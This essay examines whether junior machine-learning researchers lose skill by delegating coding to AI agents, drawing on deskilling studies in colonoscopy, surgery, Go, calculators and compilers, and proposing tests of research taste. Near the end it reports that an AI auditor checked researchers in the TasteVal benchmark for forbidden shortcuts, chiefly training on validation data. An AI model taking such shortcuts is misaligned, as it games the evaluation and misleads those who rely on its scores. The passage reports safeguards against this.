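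A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the drop, because other things changed in the same months. Poland suspended its screening program on January 1, 2022, so the centers took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that doctors may have found less because they were busier and more tired. He also doubts that people with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits.

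Budzyń and colleagues could adjust for some differences between the patients, such as age. The median age fell from 62 to 59, and doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but only 14.8% of younger ones. If the share of older patients fell by five percentage points, the detection rate would fall by about one point, far less than the six-point drop observed. Adjusting barely changed the result. But nobody can adjust for what the centers didn't record, such as how long doctors spent looking. The reason for the examination was also unknown for 37% of patients.

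Similar centers that had no detector would have made the comparison much stronger. The effect of AI could then be estimated as

effect = (after − before, with AI) − (after − before, without AI)

The Polish study had no comparison centers without AI. If detection had also fallen by four points at such centers, AI could account for only two points of the six-point drop. Something besides AI may also have lowered detection, because even on days when the detector was running, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before they had any AI. That difference could be chance, but a heavier workload or a different mix of patients would lower detection whether or not the detector was running.

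An experiment cited by Budzyń and colleagues also gives some independent reason to suspect AI. Doctors in it moved their eyes less when a detector was running. They may have been waiting for a box to appear instead of searching the whole picture.

In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias, in which a doctor accepts a wrong suggestion, from skill reallocation, in which doctors practice a task less because a machine reliably does it and focus on something else. They consider reallocation harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the machine fails. To preserve those skills, they recommend regular work with the AI turned off and separate records of doctors' performance with and without it. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that they had meant the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

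### Later studies of the same skill

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI polyp detection, then with it, then without it again. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimeters in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. After adjusting for differences between the doctors, the researchers found almost no gain from the first phase to the last. The six experienced doctors stayed between 26.7% and 28.3% in all three phases.

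Neither result rules out a small loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times those in the first, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69 but includes a 10% or 20% drop in the odds. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and the group had on average about 17 more months of practice by then, which could have hidden a loss.

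Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. If so, it would be a habit of looking less carefully, as Osmani suspects, and doctors could drop it once they knew the detector would not be marking anything for them. The experienced Norwegians also did no better with the detector than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

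Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline in unaided detection over three years at a Japanese center where half the rooms had an AI detector. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas seemed to improve, but they could have improved over three years without AI.

The most relevant study for junior researchers is *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), because it studied beginners. It compared three doctors who had trained with an AI detector and three who had trained without one. Training required at least 500 supervised colonoscopies each. In their next 1,000 examinations, all without AI, the doctors trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also found more of the flat growths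 that are easy to miss, and took about a minute longer per examination. Orzeszko and colleagues think these doctors learned to look more thoroughly because of the frequent alerts.

This is the opposite of what the implementation view would predict, but the result comes from only six doctors. The confidence interval of 2.9 to 7.6 points looks precise because it is based on 6,000 patients and ignores how much doctors differ from one another. If detection rates vary between doctors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two averages of three doctors has a standard error of 5 × √(1/3 + 1/3), or about 4.1 points. The whole difference could therefore arise because the three trainees happened to be slightly more careful.

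### Surgical trainees who lost their place at the table

In robotic surgery, a surgeon sits at a console and controls the instruments, so the machine replaces the assistant's hands more than the surgeon's. In open surgery, the surgeon needs a second pair of hands, and trainees learn by doing a little more of each operation as they improve. According to Robohub's *Beyond safety is robotic surgery sustainable*, robotic surgery weakens training mainly because one surgeon can do most of the procedure alone.

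Matthew Beane, who studies how people learn to work with new machines, spent two years observing open and robotic surgery at five hospitals and interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 more. In *Shadow Learning* (2018), he reports that the approved way of learning worked well in open surgery but poorly in robotic surgery, where trainees had little to do. He told his university, UC Santa Barbara, that those trainees got "ten to twenty times less practice".

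Only a minority of trainees found effective alternative ways to learn robotic surgery, Beane writes in *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery* (The Conversation). They specialized in robotic surgery earlier than they were supposed to, rehearsed on simulators and with videos of operations, and looked for chances to operate at the limit of their ability with little supervision. Beane calls this shadow learning because it broke the profession's norms and people tolerated it for its results. It can't work for everyone, because trainees who get extra operations become more skilled and are then more likely to get the next ones.

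This is good evidence about how trainees lose practice, because Beane watched it happen in many operating rooms. It is weaker evidence about how much skill they lost, since he didn't randomly assign trainees to different kinds of training or compare their patients' results.

Coding agents could exclude juniors in a similar way if senior researchers stop giving them experiments to run. But a junior researcher can write a linear probe by hand on any free afternoon without hurting anyone if it fails, whereas a surgical trainee needs a surgeon's permission to practice on a patient. Juniors who delegate therefore give up practice they could have had, and their mentors could restore it far more easily than a hospital could. The success of some surgical trainees also gives the implementation view some support, because practice at the edge of their ability was part of what worked. But they had also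 rehearsed a great deal, so their success doesn't show that unsupervised struggle was the part that mattered.

### Go players who got better

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Within about two years, professionals could run superhuman Go programs on their own computers.

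Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, used such a program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had made since 1950. For each move, they compared the player's chance of winning after it with the chance after the program's preferred move:

loss = *P*(win after the program's move) − *P*(win after the player's move)

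The quality of play, judged by how small a loss each move caused, had changed little for decades, but it rose markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these new moves became more likely to be good.

Professional Go players study with AI programs but compete without them, so their tournament games show how well they play unassisted. Some of their improvement must come from memory, since players can memorize the openings a program uses most. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi and colleagues analyzed 749,190 professional moves and found that players improved most early in the game, when memorized moves would help most. But players also made fewer and smaller mistakes. The gains were larger for young players than for older ones, and for weaker professionals than for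 stronger ones.

Like the Polish study, these studies compare performance before and after a new technology, so they can't exclude every other cause. The evidence that AI caused the change is stronger here because the change followed decades of little progress and the players moved closer to the programs' choices. It is hard to think of another reason they would have done that.

Go is the most encouraging example for the iteration view. A player makes a decision, and within seconds the program shows how good it was and what would have been better. Professionals used to get this kind of feedback from long discussions after a game, and the strongest players in the room could all be wrong. Players could benefit from the programs while still choosing their own moves. The chess learners who could see the best move before choosing stopped working out moves for themselves at least part of the time,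 and they improved less than learners who couldn't see it.

### Calculators and compilers

Supporters of delegation often compare coding agents with calculators. Researchers have tested many times whether calculators ruin children's arithmetic, as teachers once feared. *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (Hembree and Dessart, 1986) combined 79 research reports. Students who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally improved at pencil-and-paper exercises and problem solving. The exception was fourth grade, where long-term calculator use seemed to hold back average students' basic skills.

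Ellington (2003) combined 54 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Calculators on Students' Achievement and Attitude Levels*. Students' skills improved when they could use calculators both in lessons and in tests. When the tests didn't allow calculators, the results were mixed, but she found no sign that calculators had hindered the development of mathematical skills.

These students still had ordinary mathematics lessons, so the research doesn't show what would happen to children who never learned arithmetic. A calculator also leaves most of a word problem to the student. To find the price of 12 tickets at $8 each with a 25% discount, the student has to decide to multiply 12 by 8 and then by 0.75 before the calculator can help. But a coding agent asked to "test whether the model knows which statements are false" will also choose which calculation to do.

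Programmers have their own version of the calculator argument, which holds that each new layer of tools makes the skill below it dispensable, and that instructions in plain English are the next layer. Early programmers wrote instructions for a particular processor. In 1957, IBM released a Fortran compiler, a program that translated formulas and short commands into those instructions. Many programmers doubted that a machine could do this as well as they could, but today very few can write processor instructions, and hardly anyone thinks they are worse programmers for it. Later languages took over managing memory, and libraries such as PyTorch now compute gradients that researchers once derived by hand.

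Programmers rarely have to check a compiler's work because a programming language has exact rules. A program fully specifies what the computer should do, and the compiler may only choose how to do it. An English request leaves gaps for the agent to fill. Two runs of the same agent may fill them differently and still both produce a believable graph.

Compilers do make mistakes. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, found more than 325 unknown bugs by feeding randomly generated programs to widely used compilers, and PyTorch's compiler has silently corrupted the results of real models. What matters is how often this happens. Let *e* be the chance that a tool's output contains an error, *D* the hours a person loses if nobody notices it, and *c* the hours needed for a check that would find it. Checking is worthwhile if

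*e* × *D* > *c*, or *e* > *c*/*D*

Suppose a check takes one hour and an unnoticed error wastes 20 hours. Checking saves more time than it takes, on average, if more than 5% of outputs are wrong. If an agent is wrong a fifth of the time, an hour of checking saves four hours on average. If a compiler is wrong once in 10,000 times, the same hour of checking saves about seven seconds.

Supporters of delegation can answer that agents keep improving, and their error rate may well fall below the threshold for routine code. But the threshold is lower when errors do more damage. If a wrong result sends a group in the wrong direction for 1,000 hours, the same check saves more time than it takes, on average, even if only one result in 500 is wrong.

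In *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002), the programmer Joel Spolsky argued that even reliable software layers sometimes fail to hide what is underneath. They save people time working but not time learning, because someone has to understand the lower layer when it causes trouble. A junior researcher who never computes a gradient by hand may be fine for years and then be unable to explain why training fails. But Spolsky's argument shows only that somebody needs the old skill. Most researchers have never looked at processor instructions, and they ask a specialist on the rare occasions when those instructions matter.

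### Which of these does machine learning research resemble?

The good and bad outcomes differ in how accurate the feedback was, whether people still made a decision before the machine did, and whether they needed the old skill to supervise the new tool.

| Work | Feedback on the person's decisions | Who decides first | Is the old skill needed for supervision? | Effect on unaided skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
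| Colonoscopy with a detector | Good for polyps found, almost none for polyps missed | Often the machine | Yes, because the detector misses some | Disputed |
| Robotic surgery | Good, but trainees get few chances to act | The senior surgeon | Yes | Most trainees learned too little |
| Go with superhuman programs | Fast and very accurate | The player | No, players compete alone | Better |
| School calculators | Exact for the arithmetic | The student | A little, to notice typing errors | Mostly unharmed, except perhaps in fourth grade |
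| Compilers | Exact about rule violations | The programmer | Rarely | Largely lost, and few people miss it |

Feedback in machine learning research is more like feedback in colonoscopy than in Go. A doctor who misses a polyp may not find out for years, if ever, and a junior researcher who misses a silent bug gets no signal either. Small experiments can provide feedback closer to Go's if the junior predicts the result first and the code has passed the sanity checks. Asking an agent whether an idea is promising doesn't provide comparable feedback.

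A junior researcher using a coding agent can still decide first by writing down the statements, the layer, the baseline and the expected score before the agent starts. This puts them in the position of the Go player or the student with a calculator. A junior who describes a goal and waits for a graph is more like a doctor waiting for a box to appear. Coding agents make this very easy, and beginners can't specify choices they don't know exist, so many juniors will end up closer to the doctors unless a mentor insists on a written plan.

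The comparison with calculators and compilers is weakest for supervision, because agents still make errors that a person has to catch. In this respect, researchers are more like surgeons and endoscopists. But supervising agents may require a narrower skill than the one researchers are giving up. An endoscopist finds polyps with the same eyes and habits whether or not a detector is running, so losing those habits directly harms supervision. A researcher who supervises an agent has to read code, run sanity checks and recognize an implausible score, and can practice all of these without writing the training loop.

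## Does it matter whether hand-coding comes first?

Some researchers take a middle position. They think juniors need to write their own experiment code for a limited period, and that delegating it does little harm once they have gained the intuitions that come from doing so. Karamanis comes close to this view when he says his experienced colleagues use agents safely because they learned the work first.

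The position depends on how much early coding improves what people later learn from delegated experiments. Suppose a junior has 300 hours, and an experiment takes six hours by hand or two with an agent. A handwritten experiment teaches one unit, while a delegated one teaches a quarter of a unit to someone who has never coded (all these numbers are invented). Coding throughout yields 50 units and delegating throughout yields 37.5. Now suppose that ten handwritten experiments are enough to double what the junior learns from each delegated one. The junior spends 60 hours on those ten and delegates the other 120, for a total of

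10 × 1 + 120 × 0.5 = 70 units

If the early coding raises the value of a delegated experiment only to 0.3 units, the total is 46, and the junior would have done better to write everything by hand. If the value doubles but falls back to 0.25 units halfway through the delegated experiments, the total is 55, still slightly better than writing everything by hand.

### Nanda's schedule

Nanda's September 2025 guide for newcomers to his field takes roughly this approach. It starts with at most a month of basics, or about 200 working hours by his count. Newcomers write from scratch a simple transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. They also learn the field's core techniques well enough to code them for a small model. These include linear probes and activation patching, in which a researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another to see which ones change its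 answer. They may look things up and get help from a language model. Nanda cares more about whether they can explain each technique correctly than about what they can write from memory.

People then spend a few weeks on small throwaway projects, each followed by a review, before moving on to sprints of one to two weeks. At the end of a sprint, they should drop the project unless it looks very promising.

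Nanda's rules for using AI change between coding tutorials and projects. During tutorials, newcomers may use a chatbot only as a tutor and may not copy its code. During projects, he considers it a mistake not to make AI a core part of coding. He recommends Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, because it makes the AI's code easier to read than Claude Code does. He calls Claude Code tempting but bad for learning, and would use it only for first drafts and throwaway work.

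Nanda still recommends some hand-coding, though. He tells people to try writing code themselves whenever they learn a new library. If an AI system wrote most of the code for a key experiment, he recommends rewriting it by hand before publishing.

Nanda gives no data for the one-month limit. He meant it to stop people from studying for months before they try any research, not to estimate how much coding builds taste. His own list of skills also suggests that a month may be too short to learn to spot subtle bugs, which is the most important lesson of coding on the implementation view. People get feedback on writing and running code within minutes or hours, but he thinks they learn to spot subtle bugs more slowly, so a junior who starts delegating after a month may have had little practice at it. Nanda also expected his advice on language models to go out of date fast, and coding agents have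 improved a great deal since.

BlueDot's rule to leave all the coding to AI applies to a 30-hour sprint, about as long as one of Nanda's small projects. Nanda also wants people to use AI heavily at that stage, so the rule conflicts less with the ban on copying code than it seems to. The two differ more about what to do with the code, since Nanda wants people to be able to read it and BlueDot has them question the model about it.

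### Does research on expertise support this order?

According to Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues combined 60 studies of the expertise reversal effect, with almost 6,000 participants. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with more support, by 0.505 standard deviations, while those with a lot did better with less support, by 0.428. The effect was strongest in higher education.

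This supports the idea that the right training changes as people learn, but hand-coding first looks like the wrong order. Teachers who follow this research give beginners a lot of help and then withdraw it. One method is fading, which the psychologists Alexander Renkl and Robert Atkinson studied. A student begins with a complete worked example, then gets one with the last step missing, then one with two steps missing, and finally solves a whole problem alone. Someone who codes by hand first and delegates to an agent later gets the agent's help only after the beginner stage.

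The contradiction mostly disappears if we separate explanation from delegation. Nanda's newcomers get plenty of explanation in their first month, from tutorials and a chatbot tutor. He also suggests exercises where learners fill in the empty functions of a mostly written program, much like a partly faded example. Later, the agent takes over work that the junior presumably already understands. The research gives good reason to support beginners heavily while they code, but it provides little evidence on whether experienced people can safely stop coding.

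It also gives a reason to doubt that one period of coding is enough for a whole career. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* points out that "expertise" in these studies means narrow knowledge of a particular task. A junior who has written twenty linear probes is still a beginner at reinforcement learning. Nanda's advice to start by hand again with each new library fits this better than a single month of hand-coding does.

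*AI Cosmos* (2026) looked at prior knowledge in students learning to code with AI. Each student used an ordinary assistant, an AI teacher, or a learning environment in which they wrote, ran and debugged programs with the same underlying model. The learning environment produced the largest gains both for students who scored below the median on a pre-test and for those who scored above it, so there was no sign that the better-prepared half would have learned more from the ordinary assistant. But only 54 of the 100 students who took the pre-test finished the study, which leaves about nine for each combination of condition and prior knowledge. Most were also in their first year at university, so even the better-prepared half were probably beginners.

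### Studies that change when people get AI

The most direct test of order is *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026). The researchers asked 393 people to play a city council member deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused. Participants were given seven documents, some of them irrelevant or untrustworthy, and justified their decision in an essay. The task is a little like judging messy results, because the evidence conflicted and nobody told participants which documents to believe.

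Each person had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a GPT-4o chatbot during the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to documents and judgments about how trustworthy those documents were, and lost points for errors.

| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled, 30 minutes |
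|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

Among people given 30 minutes, one group had the chatbot for the first 10 minutes and another had it for the last 10, so both worked alone for 20 minutes and only the order differed. Those who began alone scored 1.26 points higher. That is about 2.1 standard errors, which is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of groups compared. There is stronger evidence for the broader pattern that people who began alone gained much more from the extra time than people who began with AI (*p* < 0.001).

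People who started with the chatbot also came up with hardly any more arguments of their own when given 30 minutes than when given 10. Zhi and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's first answers narrowed their thinking. People who got the chatbot at the end wrote less one-sided essays than people who never had it, apparently because some of them asked it for arguments on the other side. A junior researcher could likewise interpret a graph alone and then ask an agent for objections.

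However, the experiment measured the quality of one piece of work, not what people could do later. Working alone for the first 20 minutes is also very different from coding by hand for a month. When people had only 10 minutes, they did better with AI from the start, so juniors under pressure to produce results quickly have a good reason to use AI first, even though they may learn less that way.

Zhi and colleagues also describe a study of mathematics practice in which explanations from a language model helped students most when they had tried the problems first. In a study of creative writing, people had more original ideas when they used a model only in the second half of the session than when they used it throughout.

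*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) followed students for longer, in a course on mathematical proof. Some students, chosen at random, got access to AI help earlier than the rest. They scored higher on homework while they had the help, but not detectably higher on the next exam, which they took without AI. The exam also gave no sign that early access did harm. The other students hadn't had access yet, so the exam compares students who had some AI help with students who had none. It doesn't test whether it matters if AI help comes before or after unaided work.

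A medical trial is evidence that learners don't need to work unaided first. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people learned to judge whether nodules were cancerous. One group had full AI help on the first 15 cases. On later cases without AI, that group was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 82.4% for a group that had less detailed help and 77.8% for people who had never had help. The AI seems to have worked like a set of annotated examples. A coding agent might do the same if it explains why it chose a layer and a baseline, but it would not if it returned only a graph.

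Studies of programming have mostly not been designed to test whether order matters. *ChatGPT in Introductory Programming* (2025) had 27 students do one assignment with ChatGPT and one without, and balanced the order so that it would not affect the comparison. In *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025), everyone worked without the AI assistant first, so the study could not compare different orders.

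Some evidence suggests that people who know more use AI better. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) found that less prepared students were more likely to rely on direct answers or not use the assistant at all. It recommends attempting problems before consulting AI. But the study compared students who already differed in preparation, and it covered one session with an immediate exam, so it can't show that a month of preparation would have changed how the less prepared students used AI.

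### Ways to keep the lessons while delegating

Juniors who don't code everything by hand may still learn some of what it teaches. Of the practices people recommend, explaining the code back has the best evidence. After an agent writes the probe, the junior would close the file and explain which activations it reads and how it calculates the score. They would then check the explanation against the code, because an unchecked explanation can repeat a misunderstanding. The experiments on self-explanation suggest that this would help. *Knowledge Markers* (2026), which reviews studies of beginning programmers who use AI, also concludes that learning depends partly on what they have to explain and verify. None of this research tested whether explaining code improves judgment about experiments.

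Another practice is for the junior to investigate one anomaly before asking the agent about it, such as why the probe's score collapses on sentences containing "not". This is mostly advice, but there is related research on learning from other people's mistakes. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (2025) combined 177 comparisons from 42 papers. Learners who studied wrong solutions did better than those who studied correct ones or solved problems, but only by 0.136 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner in the first group would beat about 55% of the others. The benefit was larger when learners had to explain the error or received an explanation, so just reading an agent's bugs will probably teach little. An anomaly is also harder than a wrong solution in a lesson, because the junior doesn't know whether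 there is a mistake at all.

Predicting the result before running the experiment is also advice, though it takes very little time. The mathematics study and the research on productive failure both suggest that people learn more from an answer if they first attempt the problem, but predicting a result is a much smaller attempt than solving a problem. A junior who writes down "about 80%" without thinking probably gains very little, whereas one who works out what a classifier without activations would score has already done part of the experimental design.

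The better reason for the junior to write the critical function by hand is that a second, independent version can expose a bug. For a probe, this might be the function that matches each list of activations with its label, since an error there could change the conclusion. If the agent's code gives 97% and the handwritten version gives 81%, at least one of them is wrong. The generation effect suggests that the junior will also remember the function better, but the junior has to work it out rather than copy it. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, people who retyped the assistant's code learned no more than those who pasted it.

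Johnny Tian-Zheng Wei, who gives advice on using coding agents for machine learning research, recommends that researchers do a different part of the work themselves: designing the overall structure of the code. His reason is that Claude can find its way around a messy codebase but they can't. He wants researchers to stay in control of their code, which may also help them learn, but he presents no evidence for either effect.

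### How much is enough, and does it last?

Nobody seems to have shown how much hand-coding is enough. To find out, researchers would have to vary how long people code by hand before they get an agent, and none of these studies did. Research on expertise doesn't give a number either, because prior knowledge is a matter of degree, with no exact point at which someone stops being a beginner.

It is also unclear whether the benefit fades when people stop coding. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* tested its 55 students again later. Among those who had coded without AI, 4% couldn't recall a single line of their program, both right after the session and at the later test. Among those who had used ChatGPT, the share rose from 24% to 41%. So people may forget code more slowly if they wrote it themselves, at least for a while.

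But remembering code and judging results are different skills. *Educational Implications of Expertise Reversal Effects in Learning and Performance* (2012) mentions studies in which medical students sometimes recalled specific cases better than experienced doctors, which doesn't mean the students were better at medicine. Karpathy may likewise be losing the ability to write code by hand without losing his sense of when a training run has gone wrong. If that sense lasts, a month or two of hand-coding is little to ask of a junior researcher. If it fades, researchers will need to keep doing some experiments by hand throughout their careers, as some doctors recommend for work with AI detectors.

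## How can research taste be measured?

Testing whether a researcher's judgment outlasts their ability to code requires a way to measure that judgment. People usually go by papers, citations and a mentor's opinion, but all three have become less useful since junior researchers started working with AI agents.

An agent can help a junior researcher finish more papers without changing their judgment, which is why Alice and Bob looked the same to a hiring committee. Citations take years to accumulate and depend on much besides judgment. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models to guess which of two papers from the same field and year had more citations, using only titles and abstracts. Their best model was right 82.7% of the time. So much of what predicts citations is visible in a paper's topic and summary, and an agent can suggest both. Tong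 and colleagues concede that citations are an imperfect measure, since some influential papers attract few at first.

Mentors mostly see finished work, which AI is good at polishing. In a blinded expert review, *IdeaTaste* (2026) found that AI-written proposals came closest to human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. So when a mentor reads a junior's AI-assisted proposal, the polish may not be the junior's own. Mentors also tend to know which juniors use agents, and many have strong opinions about it.

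### Predicting the results of experiments

Outcome forecasting tests whether juniors know what results to expect. They give a probability that each idea will work, and the usual measure of their accuracy is the Brier score. For a forecast *p* and an outcome *o*, which is 1 if the idea worked and 0 if it didn't,

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. If a person gives an idea probability *p* of working and its true chance is *q*, their expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Junior researchers therefore can't improve their expected score by sounding more certain than they are.

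Suppose two juniors, Carla and Dan, forecast the same four experiments.

| Experiment | Did the idea work? | Carla's forecast | Carla's score | Dan's forecast | Dan's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 5% | 0.0025 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 2 | No | 5% | 0.0025 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 3 | Yes | 95% | 0.0025 | 60% | 0.16 |
| 4 | No | 95% | 0.9025 | 60% | 0.36 |
| Average | | | 0.2275 | | 0.135 |

Carla and Dan were each on the right side of 50% in three of their four forecasts. Carla was overconfident, and one confident mistake hurt her score more than all of Dan's errors together hurt his. Dan was about as well calibrated as four forecasts can show, since half the ideas he rated at 60% worked and none of those he rated at 10% did.

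Carla still seems to know something, because a person who says 50% every time scores 0.25. But suppose earlier experience shows that about a quarter of such ideas work. Someone who knows only this base rate and always says 25% would score (3 × 0.0625 + 0.5625) / 4 = 0.1875, which beats Carla. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measures forecasters against this kind of benchmark with a skill score:

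skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / base-rate forecaster's Brier score)

Carla's skill is −0.21 and Dan's is 0.28. Without the benchmark, a low Brier score may only mean that the questions were easy. For example, if one idea in twenty works, anyone who gives every idea a 5% chance of working will average a Brier score of 0.0475.

Skill scores also leave out useful information. Carla and Dan put the four experiments in the same order, so they were equally good at telling promising ideas from poor ones, and only their calibration differed. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found the same split in several language models, which discriminated better than chance but were so badly calibrated that a constant forecast of 50% would have scored better. A test should report both discrimination and calibration, because a junior like Carla might need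 only an afternoon of calibration practice.

Four questions are also far too few. If the fourth idea had worked, Carla would have averaged 0.0025 and Dan 0.085, and the ranking would have flipped. A test is reliable if people get similar scores on a second version of it. If *r* is the correlation between two versions, a test *k* times as long has a reliability of about

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

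If two sets of 15 forecasts correlate at only 0.3, a test of 60 forecasts would have a reliability of 1.2/1.9, or 0.63, which is still mediocre.

### How well do experts forecast?

The closest existing data are discouraging. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers and asked 25 natural language processing researchers which idea had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. Five researchers with relevant backgrounds judged each of 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes on each. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance.

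Taking only the best forecaster on each topic raised the figure to 60.0%, but Wen and colleagues picked those forecasters by their scores on the same pairs, so some of the improvement is luck. They also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and connected it to a paper search, and it scored 64.4%. It scored 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs, where models without this training did about as well as guessing.

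With 45 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the experts' vote runs from about 34% to 63%, so they may have had some skill. Wen and colleagues also chose a difficult subset, and report that people were often misled when the more mathematical idea was the worse one. The experts' agreement is not strong evidence of skill either. Individuals sided with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, close to the figure for reviewers at a large conference, but five people tossing coins would do so 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts toward the majority.

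Pairs of published methods are therefore probably too hard for a test of juniors. If experts score at chance, the test can't distinguish juniors with good taste from the others. Questions about small experiments, such as whether a probe will still work on sentences containing "not", should be easier because the results are more regular. People may also be good at judging which results they can predict. In *SciPredict* (2026), which covers the natural sciences, experts correctly predicted only about 20% of experimental results overall, but 80% of those they considered most predictable and 5% of those they considered least predictable.

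Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, show how one could build a large set of easier questions. They had language models propose 288 changes to programs for eight standard tasks, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it, and then ran them all. Asking for both kinds kept the outcomes from being too one-sided. Many changes hardly affected the score, and a test should leave those out because chance may decide whether the score rises or falls. When two models implemented the same 66 ideas, the results differed by no more than a quarter of a standard deviation for 58 of them, so a forecaster was mostly predicting the effect of the idea rather than the way it was coded.

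In the same experiment, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas. The easiest way to cheat is therefore to consult a model. Someone has to supervise the test, because a junior researcher who did this could look like an excellent forecaster.

Juniors may also have already read about the result they are asked to forecast. Wen and colleagues asked their experts whether they had read about the ideas before, and dropped three of 225 judgments because the expert had read about both. But people can remember the gist of a result without remembering where they saw it. Juniors can also raise their scores by always picking the idea that sounds newer, because papers usually report success for their own new method. A test can prevent both problems by using experiments that nobody runs until the forecasts are in.

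### Choosing what to run

Forecasting doesn't show whether a junior researcher would have thought of running the right experiment. One way to test this is to describe two experiments and ask the researcher which is more informative.

Suppose a probe for false statements scores well, and a junior researcher thinks the probe is equally likely to be detecting falsehood or just unusual wording. Experiment A tests it on more statements like "Paris is in Japan". The probe has a 90% chance of doing well if it detects falsehood and an 80% chance if it detects wording. Experiment B tests it on popular misconceptions, where those chances are 80% and 30%. A good result in A raises the junior's confidence that the probe detects falsehood from 50% to only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 53%, while a good result in B raises it to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) = 73%. The junior's expected Brier score on this question falls from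 0.25 to 0.245 with A and to 0.187 with B.

This measures the ability to see a rival explanation and design an experiment that accounts for it. The answer key is hard to write because nobody really knows those percentages. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) uses the majority vote of expert raters as the correct answer to questions about which of two items is better. Given how the experts in Wen and colleagues' study did, I wouldn't rely on a vote alone.

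A safer answer key for a test of research taste uses pairs of experiments that have both already been run, where only one changed the conclusion. Junior researchers could still learn to pick the description that is longer or mentions a control, so the two descriptions should be the same length, and either both or neither should mention a control.

A more demanding version lets people choose a whole series of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, built eight machine learning tasks in which a "Researcher" describes each experiment in words and a fixed coding agent writes and runs it. The Researcher never sees the code. They recruited 24 human experts, who designed their experiments without AI help, and used the best attempt at each task as the standard. They then measured taste by how much computing a Researcher needs to reach a given score:

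compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours / Researcher's GPU hours

Someone who gets as far in 20 hours as the expert did in 40 has a multiplier of 2. Opus 5.5 had an estimated multiplier of 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

Jaffe and Sherburn designed this test for AI models, but their experts also took it, so juniors could too. It would be fair to people who had delegated their coding, since nobody could gain an advantage by coding faster. But the test hides the code, so if people who code by hand are better at noticing that an experiment's code is wrong, it wouldn't measure that skill. The tasks also have quick feedback and a clear score, which much research lacks. One attempt can take 40 hours of computing and five days, so each junior could do only one or two, too few for a reliable score.

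Jaffe and Sherburn also had to guard against cheating, so they kept the tasks secret, hid the final test scores from the Researcher and had an AI auditor look for forbidden shortcuts. The most common shortcut was training on the validation data, which raises the score without requiring any taste.

### Finding planted bugs

A planted-bug test gives a junior researcher an experiment's code, logs, graph and short write-up, with an error deliberately hidden in them. It is the most direct test of the suspicion of results that people are supposed to learn from silent bugs. No one seems to have used it to compare juniors who code by hand with juniors who delegate the coding.

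Some packages have to be sound, or juniors could succeed by distrusting everything. A simple score is

detection score = share of faulty packages flagged − share of sound packages flagged

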